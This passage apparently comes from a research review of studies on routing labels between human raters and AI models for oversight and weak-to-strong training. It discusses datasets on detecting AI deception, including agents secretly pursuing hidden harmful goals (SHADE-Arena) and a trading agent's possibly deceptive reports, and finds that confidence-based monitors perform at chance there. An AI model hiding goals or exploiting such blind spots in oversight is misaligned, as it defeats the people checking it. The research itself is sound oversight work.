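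Jain and colleagues found a task on which routing worked. They took 1,918 sentences from a Google chatbot's replies and asked 475 people recruited online to judge whether each was accurate. Trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct labels. The AI was a Gemini model that searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

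The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of the human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Using the human answers for those sentences fixed about 30 more errors than it introduced, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly overstated, although accuracy was also higher than the AI's with a range of other cut-offs.

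They give two reasons for the success. The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were difficult for the AI.

### Two broader tests

Xu and colleagues tested routing on a wider range of tasks, using 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. They compared 420 people with GPT-5-mini. They excluded one dataset on which GPT-5-mini was almost perfect, then used 40% of the remaining questions to set up the routing and tested it on the other 952.

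People scored 49.9% and the AI scored 68.9%. The best routing method, which chose between their answers, scored 69.3%. That is 0.4 points more than the AI alone, or about four questions out of 952, and the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance. Routing also had little room to help, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The reverse was about three times as common, so when only one of them was right, a router would have to pick the correct answer about three-quarters of the time just to match the AI alone.

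Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which people and AI performed more similarly. Their 3,957 questions come from eight datasets, most of them related to safety. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Three people answered each question without help, and three more answered it with each of two forms of AI assistance. They counted the answer most of the three gave as the human answer.

Without help, people scored 62.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. A router that always picked the right answer when either had it would score 78.0%. To match Sonnet, a router would need to choose correctly only 55% of the time on the 28.2% of questions where exactly one of them was right.

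Even so, routing between the human and the AI by confidence added little. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. For each, they tried up to three rules: use the more confident source, use the human when the AI's confidence is low, or predict from both confidence scores which source is right. Even with the best rule for each combination picked in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below using the better source alone.

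That is a demanding standard, because a developer would not know in advance which source was better on each dataset. Across all the test questions, the best rule for choosing between unassisted people and Sonnet did about one point better than Sonnet alone, while perfect routing would have done 12 points better.

### Lucky guesses

Perfect routing may be out of reach, because its score includes lucky guesses. In Liar's Bench, one of the eight datasets, the task is to judge whether an AI's message is deceptive. Sonnet scored 46.6% on the test questions, and perfect routing between Sonnet and people would score 61.5%. If coin tosses replaced the people, they would be right on about half of Sonnet's errors, and perfect routing would score about 73%.

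The coin's labels contain no information about deception, so no real router could identify which ones to trust. The 12.7% of questions that only people answered correctly must also include some lucky guesses, and nobody knows how many. Evidence that people are usually right when they disagree with the AI on some recognisable kind of question is more useful, because a router could then choose the human labels for those questions.

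### Why confidence is a poor guide

Routing requires confidence scores that tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and calibration doesn't guarantee this. An AI that is right on 65% of questions and reports 65% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify which answers are wrong. AUROC measures how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. In the study by Shi and colleagues, it was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for that of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.64 for the level of agreement among the three people.

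Confidence scores can be least informative where oversight matters most. Xu and colleagues tested 39 ways of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence. The best had an AUROC of 0.81 on a mixture of subjects, but all of them scored about 0.50, no better than chance, on three datasets about deceptive AI behaviour. In one of these datasets, an AI agent carries out office tasks while sometimes pursuing a hidden harmful goal. GPT-5-mini confidently misjudged about 40% of these cases. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this, because they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

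Mixing subjects can also make confidence look like a better guide to correctness than it is. If a model is sure about easy subjects and unsure about hard ones, its confidence scores will separate right from wrong answers fairly well overall, even if they can't do so within any one subject. Shi and colleagues therefore calculated AUROC separately within each dataset in some of their tests.

Asking the AI the same question several times isn't enough to identify trustworthy labels. On questions about whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times. The rule that chose the more confident source therefore kept 39 of these wrong answers over the people's correct ones.

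When the AI has low confidence, it may be wrong, but a person may be wrong too. On culture questions where Sonnet's five answers were split, people were right in 33 of the 50 disagreements in which one side was right. On reasoning puzzles, they were right in only 11 of 28. People can also agree on a wrong answer. In most of the puzzles where the router wrongly preferred people to Sonnet, at least two of the three people had answered "unknown" to every part.

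### Choosing by subject

A developer supervised by someone with a jagged profile might not need to judge every question separately. It could be enough to know which subjects the person is good at. The test results from Shi and colleagues give some idea of what this would achieve:

| Dataset | What people and AI had to judge | People | Sonnet 4.6 | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgent | Whether a household robot should refuse a task | 84.7% | 78.3% | 88.3% |
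| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 46.9% | 46.6% | 61.5% |
| FACTS | Factual questions that require a web search | 80.4% | 81.2% | 91.2% |
| CulturalBench | Which statements about a culture are true | 71.0% | 72.8% | 83.7% |
| Attune | Which of two replies a user preferred | 46.1% | 53.4% | 70.4% |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent is secretly doing harm | about 61% | 68.9% | 84.9% |
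| BBEH-Safety | Reasoning puzzles | 39.9% | 49.2% | 60.5% |
| Diff-Aware | Bias and fairness, from legal and medical sources | 37.9% | 84.5% | 91.4% |
| All test questions | | 64.6% | 67.0% | 79.1% |

People were clearly more accurate than Sonnet on only one dataset. Using people's answers on that dataset and on Liar's Bench, and Sonnet's on the rest, would have raised accuracy by about one point. People were more accurate than Gemini 3 Flash on three datasets, and the same approach would have raised accuracy by about two points. Most of the disagreements that perfect routing exploits are within datasets, so knowing the average score for each subject would not resolve them.

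The unevenness here is weaker than in the four-skill example, where replacing the human's labels on C and D with the strong model's answers would raise accuracy from 70% to 92.5%. There, choosing between the human's labels and the model's answers by subject would be enough. The eight datasets may look more even partly because the researchers looked for tasks on which both sides make mistakes.

It's also hard to describe in advance what people are good at. Xu and colleagues found some plausible patterns in the disagreements between people and the AI. People were better at spotting social manipulation and everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. On factual questions, every case in which only people were right involved a single fact that anyone could look up.

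Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written rules and had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, use them to send each new question to a person or to itself. Averaged over the eight datasets, this was about one point worse than always using the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Results improved on Liar's Bench but got significantly worse on CulturalBench.

The rules were also hard to apply consistently. One rule sent careful step-by-step work to people, while another sent formal reasoning to the AI. When the researchers added examples to the instructions, 20 of 54 logic puzzles switched from one source to the other because the model now described them as the other kind of task.

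### Where people corrected the AI

Some datasets showed strong patterns in who was right when people and Sonnet disagreed. On simple robot tasks, people were right in 48 of 50 disagreements over unsafe requests, which they refused and Sonnet accepted. Sonnet was right in 15 of 16 disagreements over safe requests, because people refused too often.

The pattern reversed in one part of Liar's Bench, where a trading agent reports to its manager after receiving insider tips. Sonnet wrongly labeled as deceptive 31 honest reports that people judged correctly, while people made that mistake on only two that Sonnet judged correctly. But Sonnet caught four deceptive reports that people missed.

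These differences may partly reflect caution rather than knowledge. People were quicker to refuse a robot task, and Sonnet was quicker to suspect a lie. If so, a developer might get some of the benefit of asking a person about every case by making the AI more or less cautious on each kind of task. A small set of trusted human judgements could show which way to adjust it.

Each CulturalBench question lists several statements, and usually exactly one is true. The best clue to whether the person or Sonnet was right was how many statements Sonnet marked as true. Among disagreements in which one side was right, people were right in 96 of 119 when Sonnet marked more than one statement as true, but in only 20 of 153 when it marked exactly one. A router could use this clue without a confidence score, but the clue depends on the test's format and would not help with ordinary questions about culture.

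### Showing people the AI's answer

Shi and colleagues also tested two forms of assistance meant to help raters give better labels. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Form of help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the AI alone was wrong |
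|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people did better on questions the AI got right and worse on those it got wrong. But with Sonnet's suggestions, the share of questions that only people got right fell from 12.7% to about 7%, which lowers the highest accuracy that perfect routing could reach from 78% to about 72%.

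In one case, a trading agent told its manager that it had considered an insider tip, so the correct label was "not deceptive". All three people without help got this right. The three who saw Sonnet's suggestions all accepted its suggestion of "deceptive", although the correct answer was also on the list. They were less confident than the people without help.

This is a particular problem for weak-to-strong training. If the student is similar to the model that helped the human raters, the raters' labels will repeat errors the student already tends to make. The student will easily learn these errors, and the developer may mistake the agreement between people and AI for independent confirmation.

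Dividing a question into parts can also lose the question's purpose. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini do this with conversations that people were supposed to check for deception, the resulting questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Every final answer to the few deception questions in that test was wrong.

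The best results came from showing people evidence without a verdict. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help on the sentences where their AI was least confident. Showing only search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. People did better on the sentences the AI had judged correctly and no worse on those it had misjudged. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did significantly worse on the misjudged sentences.

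With more raters per sentence and the same kind of evidence, routing reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% without help. But some of these people had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a later round, unassisted people had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and the evidence no longer helped. Standard learning-to-defer methods treat a person's accuracy as fixed, so a developer would have to keep measuring it and adjusting the router.

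### What the human studies leave open

The raters in all three studies were mostly ordinary people working through an online platform, not specialists in the subjects they judged. A doctor checking medical answers might correct the AI far more often, and might also know better when to trust their own judgement. These results therefore provide little evidence about specialists, whose uneven skill should be most valuable. Models have also improved since these studies, so there are probably fewer errors that ordinary raters can correct.

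Shi and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which both people and AI made mistakes. They rejected a dataset that tested finding hidden flaws in code because a test model already scored 95.8% on it. The 12.7% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often people could correct AI in everyday oversight.

Some of the labels treated as correct are also debatable. Attune counts the reply the original user preferred as the right answer, but the raters didn't see the earlier conversation that might have explained the choice. One SafeAgent question treats slicing a potato without guidance as a task the robot should refuse. Errors in the labels can make a person look right and the AI wrong, or the reverse.

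The comparisons of assisted and unassisted people in that study don't prove that the assistance caused the change. Shi and colleagues collected the groups in separate rounds and have no record of assigning people to them at random. The assistants also couldn't search the web, while the comparison models could on FACTS and CulturalBench. This may help explain why people's accuracy on FACTS was 26 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions. But the drop in accuracy on questions the AI got wrong fits the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found when they compared different kinds of help during the same period.

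None of the three studies trained a student on the combined labels. Even one extra point of accuracy could matter if it came from removing a consistent error, such as accepting unsafe robot tasks, rather than scattered ones.
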